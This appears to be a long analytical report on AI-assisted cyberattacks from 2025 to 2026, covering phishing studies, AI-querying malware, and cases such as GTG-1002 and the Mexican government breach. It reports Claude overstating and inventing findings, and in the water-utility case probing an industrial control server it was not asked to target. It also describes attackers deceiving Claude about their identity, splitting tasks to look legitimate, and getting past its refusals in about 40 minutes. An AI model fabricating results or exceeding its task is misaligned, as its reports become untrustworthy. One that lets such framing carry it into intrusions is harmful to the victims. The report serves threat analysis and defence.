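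A much larger experiment later found that people personalised phishing emails more effectively than AI did. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 people during a university's phishing awareness training. Generic emails got clicks from 3.9 per cent of recipients, AI-personalised emails from 10.0 per cent, and human-personalised emails from 24.2 per cent. The researchers ran open-weight models on their own computers and gave them only an email address to start from, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier study.

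AI was still far cheaper. At three cents per email and a 10 per cent click rate, each click cost about 30 cents. If personalising an email by hand takes 34 minutes, as Heiding and colleagues measured, each click takes about two hours and 20 minutes of work at a click rate of 24.2 per cent. These figures cover only the click, which is the start of an intrusion.

### Why "incremental" was a fair reading

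In nearly all the published hacking cases up to mid-2025, a person carried out the attack. Google distinguished attackers who use a model to speed up their own work from those who tell an AI agent to take a malicious action itself, such as finding and stealing data. The vast majority of the use it saw was of the first kind.

This limited how much time AI could save. If the intruder at Marlow Cold Storage asked a chatbot how to list the network's administrators, the answer would arrive in seconds, but the intruder would still have to run the command, interpret the result and decide where to go next. In the earlier example, the intruder spent 55 of the operation's 100 hours spreading through the network. If a chatbot cut that time by a tenth and the rest by a third, the operation would still take about 80 hours. The attacker could hit about a quarter more victims a year, a useful but modest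 increase.

AI's help was more accurately called "incremental" for experienced hackers than for novices, and for intrusions into a single network than for mass phishing. Providers rarely established whether an attack had worked, so their reports could not measure AI's total effect across all attackers. The number of malicious users was also uncertain. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that a meaningful share of the activity could be innocent or abusive depending on its context.

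The finding also depended on people continuing to make the decisions, but in one of Anthropic's March 2025 cases Claude was already making some of them. A commercial propaganda operation had it decide when more than 100 fake social media accounts should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The operation involved no hacking, but Anthropic expected such semi-autonomous use to grow as agents improved. By November 2025, Google (2025) was reporting that attackers had gone beyond using AI to be more productive and were deploying malware that used AI in live operations.

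## Late 2025: AI carries out steps of live intrusions

In the second half of 2025, AI companies and security firms began publishing cases in which a model carried out much of an intrusion itself. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described the progression in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. In March 2025, hackers were copying text and code out of chatbot conversations. After Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, they used it to write scripts faster. By September, one group was using Claude to attack live targets with only occasional human direction.

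### How an agent changes the work

An agent differs from a chatbot mainly in the software around the model. A program such as Claude Code runs the model in a loop, executing each command the model generates and feeding back the result until the task is complete. Attackers can add tools such as network scanners through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets models operate other software.

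With an agent, the intruder at Marlow Cold Storage could ask for the customer database and leave the agent to find the right server and try stolen passwords on it. In the earlier example, a chatbot cut the intruder's work from 100 hours to about 80. If an agent took over 45 of the 55 hours spent spreading through the network, and half of the hours spent on other steps, the intruder would have about 33 hours of work left. The intruder could then carry out roughly three times as many attacks a year as without AI.

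An unreliable agent saves less work. If it reports working passwords it doesn't have, someone has to check its results, which takes skill as well as time.

### The GTG-2002 extortion campaign

The first detailed example of a criminal working this way appeared in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August. An extortionist the company calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic wrote that the campaign had "potentially" affected the organisations, so the number of confirmed break-ins may be lower.

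The operator set the aims and wrote a file of standing instructions for Claude, which contained preferred attack methods, rules for ranking targets and a false account of who the operator was. Claude then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones. Inside the victims' networks, it identified important servers, extracted passwords and disguised hacking tools so that security software would miss them. It also copied and sorted the stolen files, including patient records, bank details and a defence contractor's restricted documents.

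The operator threatened to publish victims' files rather than locking them as ransomware gangs typically do. Claude read the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted each victim's figures and the regulations it might have broken. The notes appeared when victims' machines started up. The operator demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, and usually gave victims two or three days to pay. Claude also drafted "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing individuals named in the files.

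Anthropic has not been entirely consistent about how independently Claude worked. Klein told The Verge, in an interview quoted by the security and technology news site OODA Loop, that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". But in November the company wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop", directing the operation. The August report describes some of Claude's work as real-time help and guidance during break-ins. Most plausibly, Claude carried out many of the steps while a person directed it from one to the next.

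Klein thought that one person had done work that would previously have taken a team. This is an experienced investigator's judgement of how much AI helped, not a measurement. The operator seems to have already known a good deal about hacking, since the instruction file set out methods for most stages of an intrusion. If so, AI mainly let this person handle more victims, and the case is weaker evidence of what a novice could do.

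The ransom demands were far below the thresholds for catastrophe. If all 17 organisations had paid $500,000, the operator would have collected $8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of California's $1 billion threshold, and Anthropic reported no payments. But ransom demands don't measure the damage an intruder could do. Anthropic's simulated example of the reports Claude wrote after a break-in lists destroying backups and encrypting the whole network among the things the access made possible. The same access to an emergency service would be more dangerous if the intruder wanted to shut the service down.

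### Malware that queries a model

Attackers can also write malware that queries a model while running on the victim's computer. The malware contains a written request, which it sends to the model, and it runs whatever code comes back. Ordinary malware carries its commands inside it, so security software can recognise a known program by its code. The code a model returns can differ each time, which makes it harder to recognise.

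In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five malicious programs with new AI features and noted which ones attackers had used and which appeared to be experiments.

| Program | Use of AI | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Asks Gemini to rewrite its code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Has a model write scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Experimental |
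| PROMPTSTEAL | Has a model write commands that collect documents | Used in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for passwords and keys | Used in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | Contains text meant to get past AI-based security tools | Used in operations |

PROMPTFLUX was the more ambitious of the two programs Google examined most closely. One version was supposed to have Gemini rewrite the program's entire code every hour to avoid detection. But its author had switched off the self-rewriting function in at least one sample, and Google found that the program could not yet break into a device or network. Its file names resembled those criminals use to trick ordinary users, although Google could not link it to a particular group. The program depended on access to Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected to it.

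PROMPTSTEAL did less but was used on real targets. In June 2025, Google found APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using it against Ukraine. The malware was disguised as an image generator. While the user typed requests for pictures, it queried Qwen, an open-weight model hosted on Hugging Face, for commands to gather information about the computer and copy documents. It ran these commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

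The commands were simple enough that a competent programmer could have written them into the malware in advance, so the model probably added little to what APT28 could already do. Using the model may have made the malware harder to detect, but it also left the malware dependent on an outside service that could cut it off. Google thought the group was probably using stolen access keys for Hugging Face. Google did not report how many computers the malware had infected or what it had stolen.

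QUIETVAULT avoids this dependence by using an AI tool that the victim has already installed. It steals access keys for GitHub and npm, two services that programmers use to store and share code, and then uses the victim's AI tool to search for other secrets. This could let an attacker use a model without needing their own account, which a provider could ban.

PromptLock is the New York University prototype that ESET (2025) announced in August as AI-powered ransomware. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. The program used an open-weight OpenAI model to write scripts that searched a computer, copied selected files and encrypted them. ESET said it had not seen PromptLock in any attack and thought it was a demonstration or an unfinished project, but still presented it as a sign of what criminals could do with AI.

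Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at NYU's engineering school, had built PromptLock with colleagues to test whether a model could run a whole ransomware attack. ESET learned this two days after its announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET added a correction on 3 September but kept the claim that PromptLock was the first known AI-powered ransomware. That claim is defensible as a description of the code, but PromptLock should not be counted as a criminal attack.

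The research behind it is still relevant to what criminals could build. In *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), the NYU team reported that even modest open-weight models could do the reconnaissance, write working attack code and produce credible ransom notes tailored to the victim. However, the team ran its tests under controlled conditions, and the prototype did not try to survive a restart, use advanced methods of hiding or spread to other computers. Spreading matters because an attacker at Marlow who couldn't get beyond the payroll clerk's laptop would have little to hold to ransom.

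Of the five programs Google described, only PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT relied on a model and had also been used in real operations. Both stole information, and neither was built to destroy data or disable equipment.

### OpenAI's view in October 2025

OpenAI saw less change during the same months. Between February 2024 and October 2025, it reported on more than 40 networks of abusive accounts, including some used for hacking, scams and propaganda. It found attackers repeatedly adding AI to their existing methods rather than designing new ones around it. In the hacking cases, it found no new tactics and no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities.

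In one case, Korean-speaking users seemed to divide their work among accounts, with one for setting up remote access, for example, and another for building browser extensions. They also drafted phishing emails about cryptocurrency and looked for ways to extract saved passwords from browsers. Some of the activity overlapped with a published report of phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had generated the malware in that campaign, and it could not independently determine whether the users were North Korean.

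ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests in these cases, so the users asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI said that the Russian-speaking malware developers had not used its models to run the hacking tools, and that it could not verify what happened outside its service. OpenAI therefore found attackers using a model as an assistant, which doesn't conflict with Anthropic's discovery that someone else was using an agent to break into networks.

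The two companies were also answering different questions. OpenAI asked whether AI let attackers do anything new. Extortionists had been stealing files and threatening to publish them for years, so AI could have given GTG-2002 no new method and still let it attack many more victims than one person could handle alone.

Google's evidence from Gemini was mostly similar. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected Chinese group that asked Gemini for help at several stages of an intrusion, including with cloud systems it did not know well. Google classed this as a productivity gain, as it had with similar activity in January. An Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, was a partial exception. It had previously relied on public tools but now used Gemini in research for its own malware, which Google regarded as an advance in the group's abilities. But the group also pasted in a script that contained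 the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt its campaign.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the operation that made agents central to the debate over AI and hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest account. The company attributes the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

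Klein told CyberScoop that the attribution rested on overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and on targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said the company had further evidence it could not disclose. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking.

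The operators had built a framework around Claude Code before the attacks began. A person entered a target, and the framework divided the operation into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. It tracked progress, combined the results and moved the operation from one stage to the next. Each copy was given only part of the operation, so its task could look legitimate. The operators also misled Claude about who they were.

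| Stage | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Selected the organisations and started the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped systems at several organisations at once | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Found and tested flaws, then wrote exploits | Approved the move to a live attack |
| Spreading | Collected passwords and tested where they worked | Approved their use and any access to especially sensitive systems |
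| Taking data | Searched databases and ranked the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
| Record-keeping | Documented the systems, passwords and stolen data | Apparently passed some access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the system behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. In another, Claude took two to six hours to get into a database, create a hidden account for later access and sort the contents, and the operator needed five to 20 minutes.

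The framework relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that professional security testers use, such as scanners and password crackers. The group wrote its own code mainly to connect these programs to Claude. Anthropic inferred that the approach could spread quickly, because less experienced groups could get the same tools.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The approvals in the framework therefore let the group check the quality of Claude's work as well as keep command of the operation.

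After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. In a later Anthropic study of banned accounts, Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100 and wrote that the successful intrusions had reached critical infrastructure as well as governments. Neither publication reports that the group disrupted any of these systems, although access gained for spying can later be used for sabotage.

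### The dispute over GTG-1002

Many security specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated the case, or at least had not shown enough evidence for it. Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the withdrawn ransomware study, complained about the lack of published indicators and objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf methods that defenders could already detect. The Stack pointed out that Anthropic had not named any of the hacking tools.

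Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. This helped some defenders, but small organisations without such agreements did not benefit, and independent researchers still could not check the case.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of the activity, but did not publish a calculation. The full report applies the figure to "tactical" work, while the shorter announcement applies it to the whole campaign. Those are different claims, because the framework was built before the attacks. Klein said that people built it and that this was the hardest part of the system.

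Claude's share of the work depends heavily on whether the total includes the time people spent building the framework. Suppose, using invented figures, that Claude worked for ten hours on each of 30 targets and people spent one hour on each. Claude would have done 300 of the 330 hours, or 91 per cent. If people had also spent 600 hours building the framework, Claude's share would fall to 32 per cent. But the group could reuse the framework, so Claude's share would rise with each new target.

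Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the figure hard to accept, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. She thought Claude's errors and the need for human correction pointed to advanced automation under human direction. Klein gave a similar description, calling the operation the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen but accepting that it was not fully automatic.

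Anthropic also originally claimed that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the day after publication to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The first version had overstated the rate by a factor of hundreds. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing commands, which supports Anthropic's view that nobody was directing every step. But ordinary scripts can work that fast too, so the rate alone is weak evidence of how much the model decided for itself.

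The most important question for uplift is whether the agent achieved more than ordinary automation. Mitrokotsa thought that existing frameworks and scripts could produce similar efficiencies. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done as well. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) suggested that Claude's false reports might explain why so few of the attacks succeeded.

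The low number of successes is weak evidence of how much AI helped. Large technology companies and governments are difficult targets, and nobody has published results from the same group attacking similar organisations without AI. The closest comparison is Klein's estimate that the work would otherwise have needed about ten people. If that is right, AI mainly saved labour. A wealthy state could have paid for the extra nine people, but it might not have found them easily, and a small criminal group probably couldn't have afforded them.

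Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, called the attacks themselves trivial but found the AI's coordination of them alarming. He thought critics who focused on the simple techniques were missing the point. His view fits the evidence better than either extreme. Conventional scripts can scan thousands of computers, but they follow rules that someone wrote in advance. By Anthropic's account, Claude interpreted unfamiliar systems, wrote exploits for the flaws it found and judged which stolen data mattered. Attackers have usually needed skilled people for those tasks.

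Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence, according to The Stack. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use a closely monitored American model when they could run their own, and suggested that they wanted the US government to notice. No direct evidence of this has emerged, and convenience or Claude's ability as a coding agent would be a simpler explanation.

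Later cases weakened several of these objections. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic reported in September 2026 also used Claude, which makes it less surprising that a state-linked group would risk using a monitored American service. Anthropic also found that agents did sustained hacking work for spies, criminals and a lone activist during 2026, which made it much harder to doubt that real attackers could use them this way. The company also became more open. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that security experts largely welcomed the September report, with its published indicators. Guru and colleagues disclosed that GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques from the standard catalogue, which partly answered complaints about missing technical detail.

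The critics were right that the methods were familiar. Martin reports that phishing, stolen passwords, exposed systems and software flaws were still central to successful attacks in 2026. The later cases also did not show what the 80 to 90 per cent figure measured, or how many of the 30 organisations the same operators could have broken into with conventional tools.

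## December 2025 to May 2026: wider use and a zero-day exploit built with AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that, by the end of 2025, government hackers were using AI at every stage of their operations, from choosing targets to stealing data. It had not yet seen a state-backed group gain "breakthrough capabilities" that fundamentally changed the threat. Criminals had made no breakthroughs in AI tools either.

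Google could now connect some requests to Gemini with the attacks that followed. UNC6418, a group of unknown origin, used Gemini to look for email addresses and account passwords. Soon afterwards, Google saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. An Iranian group, APT42, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or story that would get the person to respond.

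Some Chinese groups wanted AI to do more of the technical work. APT31 posed as a security researcher and had Gemini analyse possible weaknesses in specific US-based targets. UNC795, which used Gemini several days a week, tried to build an AI tool for auditing code. Google's finding did not rule out more advanced use elsewhere, because most of the company's case studies involved its own model, and Anthropic had already caught GTG-1002 using Claude to run much of an intrusion.

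Sellers of criminal chatbots were still exaggerating. They advertised one product, Xanthorox, as a private, custom-built AI that could write malware by itself. Google found that it ran on several existing AI products, including Gemini, and disabled the accounts connected to it.

### The FortiGate campaign

Two of the best-documented intrusions that winter came to light because attackers had left their own files where outsiders could read them. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking attacker who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. Firewalls control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker was probably one person or a small group, and probably wanted money.

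The attacker got into the firewalls without needing a flaw in them, because the victims had left the devices' control pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login check. The settings files held more passwords and a map of the network, which the attacker used to get into the systems behind the firewall. At several organisations, the attacker copied the entire database of account credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which ransomware gangs often disable so that victims can't restore their files. Amazon saw this as possible preparation for ransomware but did not report that any followed.

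The attacker used at least two companies' models. One wrote most of the tools and attack plans, which included time estimates and expected success rates. The attacker used the second for help moving through a particular network. In one case, they gave it a victim's full network layout, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more systems.

These plans were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. They could not fix an exploit that failed, and in their notes they recorded repeated failures against systems that owners had patched or closed off. They usually gave up on such targets and looked for easier ones.

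AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium and thought the campaign would previously have needed a larger, more skilled team. That is plausible for the work behind the firewalls, where the attacker needed many custom tools. AI probably mattered less for the initial break-ins, since ordinary programs can try common passwords on thousands of machines. The total of 600 counts devices, and some organisations owned several, so there were fewer than 600 victims. AI seems to have helped this attacker reach many weakly protected organisations without making the attacker much more dangerous to well-protected ones.

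### The Mexican government breach

The second case was a much deeper intrusion. In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, announced that a hacker had used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) lists the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility among the victims. Gambit did not think a foreign government was responsible.

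Gambit said the stolen data included 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the total presumably includes companies, duplicates or people who have died. In its full report in April, Gambit put the number of agencies at nine and blamed a small group rather than one person, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026). Gambit also listed 15.5 million vehicle records and nearly six million property records.

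Claude did much of the work inside the victims' networks. The attackers sent it more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands. They also built a program that passed information from 305 internal servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports. The attackers gave these reports to Claude to guide its next steps.

Gambit estimated that Claude generated and executed about 75 per cent of the remote hacking. Like Anthropic's figure for GTG-1002, the estimate depends on what counts as part of the attack. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the attackers had first broken into several of the organisations by hand, so they evidently had some skill. AI probably contributed most by exploring the networks and sorting what the attackers found there.

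The attackers claimed to be looking for flaws as part of an authorised programme, but Claude objected when they told it to delete logs and hide its command history, replying that a legitimate tester would need to document those actions. They got past its safeguards in about 40 minutes, although it went on refusing some requests throughout the campaign. The refusals slowed them but did not prevent the thefts that Gambit described.

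Several of the organisations involved disputed parts of this account. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. The tax authority dismissed the report, according to SC Media. OpenAI said its models had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. That is hard to reconcile with 2,597 reports, unless the models treated the work as ordinary data analysis.

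Both sides had reasons to be less than fully truthful. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, and public bodies rarely want to admit that they have lost citizens' data. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, which supports what Gambit said about the AI use but does not confirm every theft. Records of Claude's work would not be conclusive either, because Claude had reported false successes to GTG-1002.

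Gambit asked a second firm, Dragos, to help examine the intrusion at the water utility. Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial equipment, analysed more than 350 files, most of them attack scripts written by AI. Its report *AI in the Breach* confirms that the attackers had seriously compromised the utility's office network. Dragos worked from material that Gambit had recovered, so it gave a second expert reading of the evidence but did not discover the intrusion independently.

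The attackers had asked Claude to explore the office network but had not told it to look for industrial control systems. Claude found a server that connected the network to the systems for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment, and classed it as a valuable target. It then studied the manufacturer's documents, compiled a list of likely passwords and ran a large automated attempt to log in. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attackers had reached the control systems.

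This part of the case is the most relevant to the risk of catastrophe. The attackers had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and little knowledge of it, so Claude supplied expertise that few hackers have. But even with the right password for the login page, the attackers would still have had to want to disrupt the water supply and work out how to do it. Dragos found no new techniques for attacking industrial systems. It thought the main change was speed, because Claude had identified the server within hours.

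Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, argued that the attackers could "just as easily" have erased all the data and left the government's systems beyond recovery. Intruders with that much access could have done a lot of damage. But the agencies might have been able to recover from backups, and Simpson did not say whether the attackers could have destroyed those too. The attackers seem to have wanted government identities, which they could steal without shutting anything down.

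### Microsoft's findings in spring 2026

Most attackers were doing much less with AI. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), published in March, reported that attackers still used AI mainly to produce text, code or media, while people chose the targets and decided what to deploy. Microsoft had seen early experiments with agents, but not at scale. Unreliable agents and the risk of spoiling an operation were holding attackers back.

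Coral Sleet, a North Korean group, was one of the more advanced users. It used agents to create fake company websites, set up remote servers, and test and deploy malware. Microsoft called this a "fully AI-enabled workflow", but the phrase covers only the preparation of lures, not whole intrusions. The group also used AI to write and rework its malware, which Microsoft inferred partly from the green ticks, red crosses and chatty comments in the code. In a podcast from Microsoft (2026), the analyst Greg Schlomer said AI suits North Korean hackers because they like to try things quickly and build on whatever works.

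Jasper Sleet, another North Korean group, used AI to get workers hired under false names and keep them employed. The group used it to put workers' faces into stolen identity documents and disguise their accents in interviews. Once hired, the workers used AI to answer colleagues and write code. An impostor at Marlow Cold Storage would get a company laptop and a password without breaking in, and might keep both for as long as the work was good enough.

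Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) gives a click rate of 54 per cent for phishing when attackers use AI, against roughly 12 per cent for traditional campaigns. Heiding and colleagues found exactly the same rates in their 2024 experiment with 101 volunteers. Microsoft presented the rates as something it was seeing in phishing operations but described no sample of its own, so they may be the experiment's results. The company also called the difference a 450 per cent increase, but a rise from 12 to 54 per cent is an increase of 350 per cent.

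The same article gives a better-documented example of large-scale phishing, a subscription service called Tycoon2FA. It sent tens of millions of phishing emails a month and stole login sessions even from people who used a second login check. Microsoft linked it to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations since 2023, and worked with Europol and others to seize 330 of its web domains in 2026. Microsoft did not say that AI was important to the service. Criminals who rented it could attack far more organisations than the FortiGate attacker did, so it is a useful baseline for judging how much AI adds.

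Microsoft went further, claiming that the barrier to sophisticated attacks had "collapsed" and that a motivated individual could now do what once took a state's resources. The FortiGate case only partly supports this. The attacker produced as many tools as a well-funded team might have, but failed at most tasks that required a specialist's judgement.

### The search for software flaws

Finding new flaws is one of those specialist tasks, and by May 2026 several state-linked groups were trying to use AI for it. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thought that handling so many exploits would have been impractical without AI. Exploits for published flaws are useful against organisations that are slow to install fixes. Another group, UNC2814,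 told Gemini to act as a security expert and help it look for flaws in routers.

Some attackers experimented with giving a model a collection of more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities, which could help it recognise similar mistakes in new code. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents to search for and check weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company, apparently with little human supervision. Google did not report that the group got into either company.

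Account bans were also becoming less of an obstacle. Google found Chinese groups pooling accounts from several providers to share access, and trying to automate sign-ups for paid AI services, which would let them replace a banned account within minutes.

### The first zero-day exploit attributed to AI

On 11 May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that, for the first time, it had found attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. Prominent cybercriminals were planning together to attack many organisations through the same flaw, which was in a popular open-source, web-based tool for administering computer systems.

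The program could require two-factor authentication, in which a user enters a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The exploit let an attacker skip the second step, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password. The criminals could therefore have used it only where they already had stolen credentials or could obtain some.

The program's developer had hard-coded a mistaken assumption about what to trust. A building would have a similar flaw if visitors had to show a pass everywhere except at the staff entrance, because the architect assumed that only staff could reach it. The door and the guard would both work as designed, but anyone who found a way to the staff entrance could walk in.

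Automated tools often miss this kind of mistake. Some feed a program large amounts of unusual input and watch for crashes, but this mistake would not cause one. Others search the code for known dangerous patterns, and an exception to a login rule can look normal. A language model can read the code, infer what the developer intended and detect that the exception defeats that purpose. However, Google's analysts thought leading models still struggled with the complicated access rules of large companies' systems.

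The analysts were confident that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it, but the clues in the script, which also included detailed help menus, mainly support the claim that AI helped exploit it. The type of flaw makes it more likely that AI also helped find it, but doesn't prove this, because human researchers find flaws based on mistaken assumptions too.

Some press coverage was less cautious. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls the exploit the first confirmed case of its kind, although Google had inferred the use of AI from the code and published no prompts. According to Common Dreams, the New York Times noted that Google had not said exactly when the thwarted attack took place, whom it targeted or which model the criminals used. Google's announcement came a month after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos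 Preview because of the model's hacking ability, but it does not connect the two.

No mass attack followed, and it is not entirely clear why. Google reported the flaw to the program's maker, which fixed it, and Google said its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE reported that errors in the criminals' implementation had probably interfered with the exploit's use. If so, the attack might have failed, at least partly, even without Google's intervention. It is not known whether the model or the criminals made the errors.

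The plan could have caused serious losses, but the need for passwords would have limited them. If, for example, 20,000 organisations used the program and the criminals had working passwords for 3 per cent of them, they could have got into 600. At an average loss of $200,000 each, the damage would have been $120 million, about an eighth of California's $1 billion threshold. With passwords for a quarter of the organisations, the damage would have reached $1 billion.

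The case is good evidence that criminals could use AI for work that had long required scarce specialists. It is weaker evidence of how much AI added, because these were established criminals who might have found or bought a zero-day anyway. It also can't show how often this happens. Google's John Hultquist thought there were "probably many more" zero-days for every one that investigators could trace to AI, but he gave no estimate.

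## June to September 2026: AI does much of the work for states, gangs and individuals

By the summer of 2026, spies, criminal gangs and at least one lone activist were working much as GTG-1002 had, with AI agents doing most of the technical work under human supervision. The best evidence is a report Anthropic published on 10 September, which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, Claude attacked systems directly or coordinated other agents, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

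The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no use of Fable or Mythos models in the hacking cases, so these cases do not show what attackers could do with the company's most capable models.

| Group | Who they were | Organisations targeted | Results Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian spies | More than 20 | Mail from at least eight organisations; identity records from a North African authority |
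| GTG-50014 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | No total given | Several breaches, one exposing about 200 customers of a software provider |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group including two undergraduates | About 50 | Access or data theft at three organisations |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies in one campaign | Data from an earlier victim; one AI supplier's access keys |

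Some news coverage treated targets as victims. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says that the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes organisations that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance.

### Russian espionage and the hotel Wi-Fi attacks

GTG-20006 wanted military and diplomatic secrets, especially about Ukraine and its drones. Its AI agents set up phishing websites and servers, sent the emails and watched for people who fell for them. Claude also ran commands inside victims' networks, collected passwords and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A person decided whom to attack and otherwise stepped in mainly to change the agents' standing instructions. Scheduled jobs ran unattended, renewing stolen logins and copying files from victims' cloud storage.

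The group copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and took mail from other victims, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. At the North African authority, it stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. It also took over victims' WhatsApp accounts and gained access to live camera streams. In other cases, Anthropic reported only attempts. For example, the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies.

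Anthropic thinks automatically rebuilding malware could take away one of defenders' advantages. Spy groups used to need skilled people to write a new version of a program once a security firm had learned to recognise it. GTG-20006 set up its agents to keep changing its program until security products no longer flagged it. Anthropic says attackers can outpace defenders this way "at least in theory", but it did not report how long a rebuild took. The method works best against products that recognise malware by its code. At Marlow Cold Storage, a rebuilt program would still have to read the payroll clerk's saved passwords and send them out, so a product that watches for that behaviour might catch it.

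The same group attacked travellers through hotel Wi-Fi. Hotels often pay an outside supplier to run the network that guests log in to. Anthropic found that the group had broken into at least three of these suppliers and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers. If Marlow's sales director had stayed at an affected hotel, a false update notice could have appeared on their laptop, and following its instructions would have given the spies access to the device. The group combined the data it stole from guests' devices with hotel records to identify people connected with Ukraine.

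Several investigators saw parts of this campaign. ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, describes attacks since June in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), published on 31 July, dates the start of the attacks to early May and attributes them to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft found affected networks in several countries but did not say how many travellers lost data.

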